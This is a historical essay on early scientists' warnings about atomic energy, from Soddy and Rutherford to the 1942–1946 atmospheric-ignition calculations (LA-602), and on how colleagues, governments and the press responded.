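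Nobel himself was more optimistic. The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner remembered him telling her that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because nations would disband their armies once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. Soddy rejected this argument in Aberdeen ten years after Curie's lecture. Curie did not use it, and a wagon killed him in a Paris street in April 1906 before he could develop his own view.

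### Rutherford's hope for delay

Rutherford landed in Auckland on 30 August 1914, less than four weeks after Britain entered the First World War, and a reporter asked him about the atomic bombs in Wells's new novel. The interview, titled *Radio Activity* and kept in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, shows him unworried. He called Wells's idea a dream of the future because physicists still had no way to change the rate of radioactive decay. He also said that a pound of the gas that radium gives off would produce 10,000 horsepower and melt any container, and that with enough of it someone might build a machine like the heat ray in Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

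The power he gave is about right, since a calculation with modern constants gives roughly 12,000 horsepower. But the gas has a half-life of less than four days, and maintaining a pound of it takes about 70 tonnes of radium. The world's stock of radium in 1914 was less than a hundred grams.

By the spring of 1916 he was less relaxed. In a talk in Manchester he said that scientists wanted to learn how to release the energy in radium at will, which would begin a new era of cheap power. He added that, fortunately, they had not yet found a way, and that he personally hoped they would not until man "was living at peace with his neighbor". This account comes from a report in the *Taranaki Daily News* of 24 April 1916, archived by Papers Past as *Radiums Tremendous Energy*. The report uses indirect speech, so the phrasing may be the reporter's.

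The report may not have quoted Rutherford accurately. It has him saying that one pound of the material would yield as much energy as a hundred million pounds of coal, which is about 150 times too much for radioactive decay and more than 30 times too much even for fission. In 1903 he and Soddy had published a minimum figure of a hundred million calories per gram, so the reporter may have attached the right number to the wrong unit. The report also quotes him as saying that a few hundredweight would "shake, if not rend, the earth". If three hundredweight of uranium could decay all at once, it would release as much energy as 700,000 tonnes of TNT. That is about the energy of a large hydrogen bomb, which shakes the ground for a long way around but does not break the planet apart.

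Rutherford's hope resembles the one Soddy had expressed in Aberdeen a few months earlier. Rutherford wanted the discovery to come late and people to use the time to become peaceful, but he suggested no way to bring about either. His own research also worked against a delay, since the experiments that led to his transmutation of nitrogen began in Manchester during the war. According to Today in Science History's *Sir Ernest Rutherford Quotes*, he excused his absence from meetings of an anti-submarine committee by writing that if he had really disintegrated the nucleus, this was "of greater significance than the war".

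Once Rutherford had broken up atoms and seen how little energy came out, he stopped speaking of the danger. Time's *England’s Intelligentsia* describes him dismissing the belief that breaking up the atom would yield an immense store of energy, apparently at the British Association's 1923 meeting. Ten years later he called such talk "moonshine". A physicist who thinks the release of that energy is out of reach gives up nothing by hoping for delay. Rutherford got the delay, as fission was discovered twenty-two years after his talk, nine months before the next European war.

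### Eddington and Aston, who proposed nothing

Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, came to atomic energy through the study of starlight. On 24 August 1920 he addressed the mathematics and physics section of the British Association at Cardiff, where more than a thousand people had gathered for the annual meeting (Schutz, 2020, *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today*). In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars* (1920), Eddington attacked the accepted explanation of the Sun's heat, that a star shines because it is shrinking. On that theory the Sun could be only about 20 million years old, far younger than geologists thought.

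He tested this directly using the star Delta Cephei, which brightens and dims with a regular period that depends on its density. If shrinking supplied the star's light, the period should shorten by about 40 seconds a year, but observations going back to 1785 showed a change of at most a tenth of a second a year. The star must therefore have another source of energy, large enough to make it last about 400 times as long.

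Eddington thought stars got their energy by building helium from hydrogen. Francis Aston, a chemist at the Cavendish Laboratory, had just weighed atoms precisely enough to show that a helium atom has about one part in 120 less mass than the four hydrogen atoms he thought it contained. When hydrogen forms helium, the missing mass must come out as energy. Eddington calculated that this would supply more than enough energy even if a star started with only 5% hydrogen. For the Sun, that 5% would last about six billion years at its present output.

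Eddington continued that if the stars do use this energy, the dream of controlling it seemed a little nearer, "for the well-being of the human race—or for its suicide". He gave no other warning and went back to the opacity of stars, without explaining who might commit this suicide or suggesting how to prevent it.

Eddington's physics nevertheless made the danger more credible. Rutherford and Soddy had only guessed that atomic energy kept the Sun shining. Eddington had measurements suggesting that nature releases it in large amounts, and he accepted the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell's argument that high temperature triggers the release. The inside of a star is millions of degrees hotter than the furnaces that had failed to affect radium. The fuel was also now hydrogen, which is in all water, instead of a rare metal. Eddington was right about the Sun, and in 1952 the United States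 tested the first large weapon that worked by fusing hydrogen nuclei. The fission bomb came first, by a route he could not have foreseen.

Aston gave his own opinion in 1936, at the end of a Cambridge lecture on forty years of atomic theory. The lecture was part of a series on the history of science, in which Rutherford and Eddington also spoke, later published as *Background to modern science* (Needham and Pagel, 1938). Aston had no doubt that sub-atomic energy was available "all around us" and that man would one day release and control it. "We cannot prevent him from doing so", Aston said, and he could only hope that man would not use it "exclusively in blowing up his next door neighbour" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Francis William Aston Quotes*).

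Aston had voiced a fear of a runaway accident in his Nobel lecture of 1922, but in 1936 he spoke only of war. He claimed that nobody could stop the discovery and that nobody could do more than hope about its use, but the second claim does not follow from the first. Nobody could have stopped chemists from learning to make ammonia either, yet governments decided how much of it went into shells. Aston may have been right to be gloomy about governments in 1936, but the inevitability of the discovery is no evidence that he was.

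### Vernadsky on the duty of scientists

Fourteen years before Aston's lecture, the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was just as sure of the discovery but drew almost the opposite conclusion. He had followed radioactivity closely for years. Kuzmin (2013) describes a speech on radium that Vernadsky gave to an open meeting of the Academy of Sciences in December 1910, and credits him with recognising early that it was a great new source of energy. In 1921 Vernadsky returned to Petrograd from the south of Russia, where he had spent the civil war, and a publisher offered to reissue his scattered essays.

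Vernadsky's warning is in the preface to that collection, which a Russian library journal later reprinted. In *We Are Approaching a Great Turning Point in the Life of Humanity*, he wrote in 1922 that man would before long have atomic energy, and with it the power to build his life as he wished. It might take a few years or a century, but he was sure it would happen. He asked whether people would be able to use it for good rather than for self-destruction, and whether they were mature enough to use what science was bound to give them.

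Vernadsky then wrote that scientists must not close their eyes to the possible consequences of their work, must feel responsible for what follows from their discoveries, and must connect their work with a better organisation of all humanity. He admitted that thinking on these questions was still weak, and offered his essays on the history of knowledge and the organisation of research as a small contribution. The preface ends with a defence of the free individual, a pointed thing to print in Soviet Petrograd a year after the secret police had briefly arrested Vernadsky.

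Many British scientists would have rejected the idea that discoverers answer for the consequences. In his presidential address to the British Association in 1925, the mathematician Horace Lamb said that science could not fairly be asked to bear responsibility for the use people made of its gifts. *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes* (Collins, 1978) quotes the address and sums up the Association's attitude in the 1920s as "science proposes, society disposes". This division of labour assumes that society knows what is coming in time to decide. Only a few physicists and chemists could have told society about atomic energy, which is a good reason for giving them at least the duty of explanation that Vernadsky had in mind.

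His appeal is much weaker as a guide to action. A chemist who accepted it would not know whether to publish, keep quiet, choose another subject or go into politics, and no scientist has the power to reorganise humanity. Vernadsky himself decided that being responsible meant continuing his work. In 1922 he founded the Radium Institute in Petrograd, and in 1940, after the discovery of fission, he pressed the Soviet Academy of Sciences to start looking for uranium.

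### Daedalus and Icarus

Eddington had closed his Cardiff address with the Greek myth of Daedalus and Icarus. Daedalus made wings for himself and his son and flew safely across the sea. Icarus flew too near the Sun, which melted the wax holding his wings together, and he fell. Eddington preferred Icarus for bringing to light "a constructional defect in the flying-machines of his day". He was defending bold theories, which teach something when they fail. Within four years, two other writers had used the same names to argue about whether science would destroy its makers.

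J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biochemist, read the first of these essays to a student society called the Heretics on 4 February 1923, and published it as *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*. He had fought in the trenches, and in 1915 he had breathed chlorine in experiments to improve gas masks. He expected more upheaval from biology than from physics, and imagined a future student looking back on the birth in 1951 of the first child grown outside the womb. On war, he argued that applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people find it unbearable and end it. The fiercest nationalists had stayed well behind the front line in the last war, but he expected aircraft and gas to expose everyone to attack in the next. Haldane therefore welcomed any invention, however horrible, that forced people to choose between moral progress and destruction.

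He defended chemical warfare with the same coolness in *Callinicus* (1925), named after the supposed inventor of Greek fire. He wrote that mustard gas killed one man for every forty it put out of action, while shells killed one for every three. He thought that people who wanted to ban gas and keep high explosive were protecting the crueller weapon because they were used to it. His ratio for gas came from soldiers with masks and medical services, so it could not show what gas would do to a city. But it was fair to ask critics of gas to show that it was worse than the old weapon, since being new did not make it worse.

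Haldane made an exception for the atom. He wrote in *Callinicus* that if people could use the forces inside it, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation. He was not worried, because he thought the problem would still be unsolved when lecturers were addressing holidaymakers on the Moon. He compared bombarding nuclei with particles to trying to open a safe by firing keys at its door from a machine gun a mile away. This was a good description of Rutherford's experiments, and it explains why so many physicists felt safe. But it does not describe a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that can split others.

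The exception also weakens the argument of *Daedalus*, because Haldane's cure requires a disaster terrible enough to change people's minds but mild enough to leave them alive and organised. In 1921 Wells had wondered whether the First World War was too small to change minds, and Haldane admitted that an atomic war might be too large. Nobody had grounds for thinking that the next war would fall in between.

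The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924). He would have liked to agree, but long experience of statesmen had taught him that they would use science to increase the power of dominant groups. He argued that science makes people better able to do what they collectively want, without making them kinder or more self-controlled. Nations want most strongly to defeat their rivals, so more science means more destruction until those wants change. The premise about what nations want is overstated, since people also collectively want clean water and vaccination, and the governments that bought poison gas paid for those too. But Russell needed only a weaker premise. If the desire to defeat rivals is strong enough to start a war every generation or so, each war will be worse than the one before.

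He did not ask scientists to stop. His only solid hope was that one power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and slowly turn its rule into an orderly world government. He was not certain that this would be better than the collapse of civilisation. He also joked about a secret society of physiologists who would kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would need a dose first, because otherwise they would earn titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Serious remedies have the same problem, since anyone powerful enough to control a dangerous technology could also misuse that power.

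Haldane and Russell agreed about nearly all the facts but disagreed about whether fear makes governments behave better. Neither had much evidence in 1924, because the same war had persuaded Haldane that people were near the end of their patience and Russell that they would put up with anything.

### The Bishop of Ripon's ten years

On Sunday 4 September 1927, during the British Association's annual meeting in Leeds, Edward Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached to the visiting scientists at the parish church. He said that man's new mastery of nature had outrun his moral growth. According to Papers Past's *Bishop’s Hint to Scientists*, he thought people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. He then suggested, "at the risk of being lynched", that human happiness outside scientific circles might not suffer if every physical and chemical laboratory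 closed for ten years. Scientists could spend the time and energy on "recovering the lost art of getting on together".

The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) adds that he exempted all physiological research. The magazine found the plan impractical but the idea behind it "highly respectable". How seriously he meant the plan is uncertain. Collins quotes a 1930 letter in which Burroughs protested to the American physicist Robert Millikan that he had made the remark "with a broad smile". But he plainly meant the premise, since he told the *Evening Standard* soon after the sermon that people could not get on without "a change of mind in man".

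The scientists' first answers were poor. Arthur Keith, the Association's president that year, had used his own address to defend Darwin, and he took the sermon for a bitter attack on it. *No Rest* (Sun, Auckland, 1927) quotes his complaint that the Church "does not realise that we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." As The Spectator pointed out, the sermon did not mention Darwinism. According to Time's *At Leeds*, the physicist Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going at 40 miles an hour. Lodge's comparison shows that some earlier fears of technology were silly, but the bishop was worried about what people would do to one another, and in 1927 Europe was still recovering from a war that had depended on trains.

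William Bragg, who had won a Nobel Prize for using X-rays to study crystals, gave a better answer as president in 1928. In the address that Papers Past preserves, he said a ten-year holiday from research was impossible because nobody could prevent interested men from continuing. He added that most active industries rested on recent science, and traced electrical engineering back to a single experiment of Michael Faraday's. He was therefore also objecting that a pause, even if it worked, would do too much damage to industry.

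The first objection was strong in 1927. Nuclear experiments were small and cheap, and the apparatus with which Hahn and Strassmann later discovered fission fit on a table. The bishop did not say who would order laboratories to close or check that they had, and after 1933 Hitler's government would almost certainly not have kept German ones closed.

The second objection matters because a pause that worked would have made a large difference. If all physics had stopped in 1927 and resumed in 1937 where it left off, Chadwick would have found the neutron in 1942, and Hahn and Strassmann would have identified fission at the end of 1948. The Second World War would probably have ended without atomic bombs. Britain would also have fought it without radar, which physicists developed from 1935, and doctors would have lacked the first sulphonamide drugs, which a German chemical company developed in the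 early 1930s. Nobody in 1927 could have foreseen these gains and losses, and even now it is hard to say which are larger. The bomb would then have arrived in the first years of the Cold War, without the peace between neighbours that Rutherford had hoped for.

Although the suggestion was made with a smile, Collins finds that scientists kept referring to it at the Association's meetings until 1939, and that after 1927 its presidents almost always spent part of their address on the benefits of science. He quotes the historian Carroll Pursell, who thinks they either vastly overestimated the support for a pause or saw an advantage in "beating a dead horse". A few came to accept the premise. The engineer Alfred Ewing, president in 1932, said that man had received command of nature before he knew how to command himself, but he did not propose any closures.

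### Controls that almost nobody proposed

None of the five who spoke about atomic energy asked for a treaty on it, inspectors in laboratories or a limit on any particular experiment. People at the time could imagine such measures, since governments had tried or discussed most of them for other dangers.

Treaties before 1939 mostly dealt with the use of weapons. At The Hague in 1899, a number of governments renounced shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders instead of shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteria in war but left its signatories free to study, make and store them. The Treaty of Versailles went much further. It forbade Germany to manufacture poison gas and required it to disclose how it had made its explosives and gases, and Allied inspectors worked in the country until early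 1927. The Allies accepted no similar rules for themselves.

Governments considered controls on research and rejected them. At the Washington disarmament conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts on poison gas advised that no one could prohibit or supervise the research that might lead to new gases. In March 1933 Britain proposed a convention that would ban making or possessing chemical and bacterial weapons, even in peacetime, and set up a permanent commission to investigate suspected breaches. Germany left the negotiations that October, and the plan was never adopted.

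From 1876, Britain did require a licence for painful experiments on living animals. Parliament passed the law to prevent cruelty rather than public danger, but it shows that the state could regulate laboratory work. The law applied to physiology, which happened to be the science that the Bishop of Ripon wanted to leave open.

A similar rule for atomic energy would have been hard to write, because until 1939 nobody could have told an inspector what to look for. The obvious target around 1930 was the effort to break up atoms with high-voltage machines. A ban on those machines would have stopped Cockcroft and Walton, whose work did not lead to the bomb. It would not have affected Hahn and Strassmann, who discovered fission using neutrons from a little radium mixed with beryllium.

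Wells and the geologist Thomas Holland came close to proposing a rule about materials, which would not have needed such foresight about experiments. In *The World Set Free*, Wells's new world government takes charge of every supply of the bomb explosive Carolinum and sends men to search for bombs that a Balkan king has hidden under hay. This is inspection and control of material, but Wells put it after the war, when the governments that might have objected had already given up their power. Holland made a real-world proposal in his 1929 presidential address to the British Association. He argued that modern armaments need more kinds of minerals than almost any country possesses, and that only the British Empire and the United States could fight for long on their own resources. Collins reports his conclusion that international control of minerals could help to keep the peace. Holland was thinking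 of the ores used in guns and engines, and uranium was then mainly a by-product of the search for radium.

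## The fear that an experiment would ignite the Earth

A few of the scientists who warned of atomic war also raised the danger of planetary ignition, in which a nuclear reaction started in a laboratory spreads through the ground, sea or air and destroys the Earth. Warning of war required guessing how governments would behave, but whether planetary ignition could happen depended only on physics, so in principle a calculation could settle it. For almost forty years nobody knew enough to do the calculation, and those who gave the warning relied on comparisons with gunpowder, dynamite and exploding stars.

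### A storehouse waiting for a detonator

In *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth*, a 2023 BBC Future article, Moynihan traces the idea to the end of a 1903 essay by Soddy. Soddy pictured the planet as a "storehouse" of explosives and imagined an experimenter coming across a "suitable detonator". In 1904 the Coolgardie Miner, a Western Australian newspaper, reported that Soddy had compared the change in radium to coal burning and dynamite exploding, though he called it far more fundamental than either.

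The image gave a fair idea of how much energy the Earth holds. By modern estimates, uranium and thorium together make up about 70 parts per billion of the Earth's mass. If all the uranium and thorium decayed at once, they would release about 1.2 million joules for every kilogram of the planet, more than a quarter of the energy in a kilogram of TNT. That is about 3% of the energy needed to scatter the planet against its own gravity, so the Earth would hold together, though probably nothing on it would survive. Soddy believed that the other elements held similar stores of energy, which would have been far more than enough to scatter the Earth.

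The comparison failed because an explosion spreads through dynamite as each part sets off the part next to it, while radium atoms break up independently of one another, as Soddy and Rutherford's own decay law implied. The two men had no evidence of any process that could spread the breakup from atom to atom.

Rutherford is supposed to have joked in 1903 that some fool in a laboratory might "blow up the universe unawares". The physicist William Whetham, who passed the joke on, explained it as a wave of atomic disintegration travelling through matter. The exact words are doubtful because other people reported them, and Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that sayings attributed to Rutherford change with time and country.

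Soddy returned to the subject in a 1904 lecture to the Corps of Royal Engineers. Freedman's *Frederick Soddy and the Practical Significance of Radioactive Matter* lists the lecture among the Corps's professional papers for that year. According to Today in Science History's *Atomic Energy Quotes*, Soddy said that all heavy matter probably held as much energy as radium, and that a man who got his hand on the "lever" controlling its release would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth "if he chose". He was warning army officers about deliberate misuse by someone in full control of the energy, whereas the fear in 1903 was that an experimenter would destroy the world by mistake.

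### Gunpowder, hydrogen and new stars

A nova, or new star, is a faint star that becomes many thousands of times brighter within days and then fades. A bright one appeared in the constellation Perseus in 1901. Moynihan writes that in 1909 the Irish geologist John Joly suggested atomic energy as the cause of novae. Others then imagined that the inhabitants of distant planets had caused them through laboratory accidents.

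Joly (1909), in *Radioactivity and Geology*, collected measurements showing traces of uranium in rocks of every kind, which gave him good reason to think that atomic energy mattered on the scale of a planet. He called uranium "an almost eternal source of thermal energy". But it releases this heat slowly, and a nova requires a sudden release. Joly's evidence also counted against Soddy's detonator. Rocks contain helium left by alpha particles, so atoms had been breaking up beside other atoms for as long as the rocks had existed without causing an explosion. This was reassuring only about particles with the energies of natural decay, and an experimenter might one day produce faster ones.

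In 1921 the German chemist Walther Nernst compared humanity to creatures living on a ball of gunpowder, who would vanish as soon as Prometheus handed them a torch. Rutherford had already broken up nitrogen nuclei, so Nernst at least knew that this was possible. But gunpowder burns because each grain heats the next one past its ignition point, and the nuclei Rutherford broke up did not set off their neighbours.

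Aston's warning, in his Nobel lecture of December 1922, had a better physical basis. Eddington thought that stars get their energy by turning hydrogen into helium, and Aston believed that a future researcher might find a way to release this energy. He also described what he called the remotest possibility, that the energy would prove uncontrollable and "detonate all neighbouring substances". All the hydrogen on Earth might then turn into helium at once, and the success of the experiment would be "published at large to the universe as a new star".

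Turning the hydrogen in one litre of water into helium releases about 7 × 10¹³ joules, as much as 17,000 tonnes of TNT and slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb. The hydrogen in all the oceans would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight years, about 400 times what it would take to scatter the Earth. But Aston did not know how hard ordinary hydrogen is to fuse. Two hydrogen nuclei can join only if one of them turns into a neutron as they collide, which is so rare that even at the centre of the Sun a nucleus takes billions of years on average to fuse. Bethe and others worked this out in the late 1930s.

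The scare of 1924 had no physical basis. Thomas Wall, an engineer at Sheffield University whose "death ray" had earlier been reported in the newspapers, announced that he was about to break up atoms. Local reporters wrote that he might evaporate Sheffield and the rest of the universe. Frightened people wrote to him, and one suggested that a married man with children would be less keen to risk destroying the human race. Wall hoped to break up the atoms with strong magnetic fields. But even a field of 50 tesla, about a million times the Earth's, changes the energy of a nucleus by only about a millionth of an electronvolt, while breaking one up takes millions of electronvolts.

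Frédéric Joliot-Curie came closest to the real mechanism in his Nobel lecture of December 1935. He and his wife Irène had bombarded aluminium with alpha particles and made a new radioactive form of phosphorus, which kept emitting radiation after they removed the alpha source. He expected researchers to bring about explosive transmutations that spread like chemical chain reactions. If they spread to every element on the planet, he said, the result would be a cataclysm, and he mentioned novae as a possible example. He supposed that investigators would try it anyway and hoped that they would take "the necessary precautions".

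The radioactive phosphorus that the Joliot-Curies made decayed without producing more of itself, and the chain reaction that Joliot-Curie's group showed to be possible in 1939 needed uranium. Most other elements absorb neutrons without releasing any, so a fission chain reaction can't spread beyond the uranium. In 1940, *Scientific American* was telling its readers not to worry.

Joly and Joliot-Curie were partly right about novae. In a nova, hydrogen from a companion star piles up on a white dwarf, the small, dense remnant of a burnt-out star, until a runaway nuclear reaction sets in. The white dwarf's gravity has squeezed the gas so tightly that at first it hardly expands as it heats up, and therefore does not cool. Air and sea water on Earth would expand at once and cool.

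### How the question became a calculation

A fire spreads if the burning part heats the material around it to ignition faster than the heat escapes. To apply this test to a nuclear reaction in the air, a physicist needs to know how often nuclei react at a given temperature, how much energy each reaction releases, and how fast hot air loses energy. Before 1942, physicists also had no particular temperature at which to apply the test.

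In 1941 Fermi suggested to the Hungarian-born physicist Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes the meeting at Berkeley in July 1942 where J. Robert Oppenheimer's group took up the idea. Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski attended, and Konopinski proposed adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses more easily. Physicists calculating whether a bomb could ignite deuterium could do the same calculation for nitrogen, and Teller saw that at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release a great deal of energy.

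Bethe later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". In 1934 he and Walter Heitler had calculated how strongly electrons radiate when nuclei deflect them, and in 1939 he had worked out the reactions that heat the Sun, so he was unusually well placed to judge both how much energy fusion would release and how much would be lost as radiation. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

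The heat gained per second for each nitrogen nucleus is ½*n*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*. Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *σ* is the cross-section (the effective target area one nucleus presents to another), *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy of one reaction. The angle brackets mark an average over all collisions, and the ½ avoids counting each pair twice.

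Most of the lost energy leaves through the electrons. Fast nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays and gamma rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Cold air is transparent enough for these rays to carry the energy away. Compressing the air would not help ignition, because it would raise the energy gain and this loss by the same factor. Nitrogen is a poor fuel because its nucleus has seven times the charge of hydrogen's. Two nitrogen nuclei therefore repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei do. At the same temperature and density of nuclei, each electron also radiates 49 times as much energy in nitrogen as in hydrogen. Since nitrogen has seven electrons per nucleus, it loses 343 times as much energy per nucleus as hydrogen does.

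### What LA-602 found

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602) dated August 1946. The check made before the first bomb test, at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, was an earlier set of calculations, which Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote up in 1943. Popular accounts often mistake the 1946 report for that check.

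Wherever they were unsure, the three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption:

1. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction every time two nuclei touched. This gave a cross-section of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). The nearest measurements available, for neutrons striking nitrogen, peaked at about an eighth of a barn.
2. They took each reaction to release 17.7 MeV, and at first assumed that all of it heated the air on the spot.
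3. They did the calculation twice, once with the electrical barrier between nuclei, about 8.5 MeV high, and once as if it did not exist.

They also considered the hydrogen in steam that a bomb might raise from the sea, and further reactions set off by fragments from the first reactions. They found that neither added enough to matter.

They gave the result as a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained. If it is above one, the reaction dies out. They found that it stayed above one at every temperature but fell rapidly as the air got hotter, to only 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. That is more than 7,000 times the temperature of the Sun's centre and roughly a thousand times what a fission bomb reaches.

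The electrical barrier explains most of the fall. At a temperature of 1 MeV, only about one collision in 500 has enough energy to overcome it, compared with more than one in five at 3 MeV and nearly four in five at 10 MeV. With 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre approaching one another at about 19,000 kilometres a second, the 2-barn assumption gives an energy gain of 1.3 million MeV per nucleus per second. At a safety factor of 1.6, the losses are about 2.1 million MeV per nucleus per second.

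A bomb would also have to heat enough air. In a small ball of air, the fast fragments escape before they give up their energy, so the three physicists considered a ball 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the fission of about 1,500 tonnes of metal, equal to nearly 30,000 megatons of TNT, or almost 600 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. In their abstract, partly reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the rays could not leave such a large hot region without striking electrons and taking more energy from them, which is called the inverse Compton effect, after Arthur Compton.

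"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is less certain in its last paragraphs. It says that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental support.

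In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory ruled out the danger for both air and sea. They calculated that the oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Compton and the three chances in a million

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday, to tell him about Teller's idea. Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943, but Ord's date of 1942 fits better with the Berkeley meeting. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations gave a firm and reliable answer that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no figure for an acceptable risk.

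The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Nautilus points out that many of the remarks she attributes to him repeat his memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and insisted that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities".

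LA-602 also gives reason to doubt Buck's figure. Comparing two rates of energy flow shows whether a reaction will spread, but does not yield a probability. To get one, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, and there is no record that anyone tried. But LA-602 is also less certain than Bethe's "impossible". It says that a self-spreading reaction was not "likely" and that it would be "unreasonable" to expect one.

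A limit of three in a million would also have been less cautious than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. That is fewer than died in the war on an average day, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

Some of the scientists at Trinity were still thinking about this possibility. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. The flash lasted longer than the chemist James Conant expected, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier risk look larger by comparison.

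Ord credits the physicists for checking but faults how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe wanted to have it. He would have liked a second, independent team and a group assigned to argue against going ahead. As a reason for distrust, he cites the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, which released about three times the predicted energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

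Castle Bravo is good evidence that expert calculations about fusion can be wrong, but it is a poor guide to how wrong the ignition calculation might have been. Castle Bravo's designers were making a best estimate, while LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger, and its narrowest safety margin applied only at a temperature that no bomb could reach. Ord's complaint about procedure does not depend on this comparison, since a sound calculation does not show that a handful of people had the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

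The physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar complaint to Bethe in March 1946, before the American bomb tests at Bikini. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He also worried that the public might turn against research altogether if it learned that physicists had relied on flimsy arguments.

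Germany's leaders heard of a similar danger in 1942, though the feared cause was fission, not fusion. The armaments minister Albert Speer recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no definite answer. According to Speer, Hitler did not like the thought of ruling a "glowing star", but he also joked about it. Nautilus attributes the weakness of the German bomb effort to doubts that a weapon would be ready in time, not to this fear.

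### Showmanship or a reasonable question

Moynihan calls the 1903 remarks baseless conjecture and suggests that Soddy and Rutherford were almost bragging, to win attention and respect for a new science. He thinks newspapers and scientists then repeated the image until it became familiar, and that this familiarity may help explain why Teller's idea caught Oppenheimer's attention. He grants that the physicists might well have had the same fear without it.

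He has a good case about 1903. Soddy put the detonator at the climax of an essay, Rutherford was joking, and their own decay law gave them no reason to expect a reaction that spreads. It is much harder to show that the image influenced Teller. Teller's group was already calculating whether a bomb could ignite deuterium, and air and water were the next materials to ask about, so he didn't need the image to raise the question. No one has produced a document from 1942 in which Teller or Oppenheimer mentions Soddy, Nernst or Aston. Familiarity with the image might explain why Oppenheimer thought the matter worth a train journey, but the size of the possible disaster might also explain it.

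Moynihan also argues that the dramatic image distracted from ordinary harms, and that nobody clearly foresaw radioactive fallout. Wells came close with the radioactive mud in his 1914 novel, though he did not imagine radioactive dust drifting across continents.

It was reasonable to ask whether an experiment could ignite the Earth before anyone could answer, because in 1903 physicists had no theory that ruled out a runaway reaction. Asking took almost no effort, and none of the people who gave the warning proposed stopping research, which would have meant giving up a great deal. A useful warning would have named the facts that could settle the matter, such as whether one breaking atom can set off another. Rutherford and Soddy had evidence on that point but did not mention it when they spoke of blowing up the world. Aston at least named the fuel and the source of the energy, and by 1942 Teller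 could also name a temperature and a reaction, which Bethe could check.

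## How colleagues, the press and the public answered

Most people who heard these warnings could not check them. Newspapers enjoyed them, the British government ignored them, and Soddy's colleagues lost patience with him once he moved on to economics. From the late 1920s, several eminent physicists told the public not to expect useful energy from the atom. Much of their physics was right, but within about fifteen years events had proved their conclusion wrong.

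### Fifty horsepower from an ounce of radium

The excitement began before anyone had measured the heat of radium. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether disks of radium would light people's bicycles. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects this and many later reactions to the prospect of atomic energy. After Curie and Laborde published their measurement in 1903, newspapers told readers that the energy in a gram of radium could lift 500 tons a mile high, and that an ounce would drive a fifty-horsepower motor car around the world at thirty miles an hour.

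Both claims are right about the total energy, but the newspapers left out how slowly radium releases it. Lifting 500 tons a mile takes about 8 billion joules, and a gram of radium releases about 15 billion as it decays to lead. The drive would last 830 hours and use about 110 billion joules, a quarter of what an ounce of radium holds. But an ounce gives off only a little over three watts, so running the car would take about 320 kilograms of radium, thousands of times the world's stock. Soddy ignored the same difficulty when he told engineers that only "one little step" remained.

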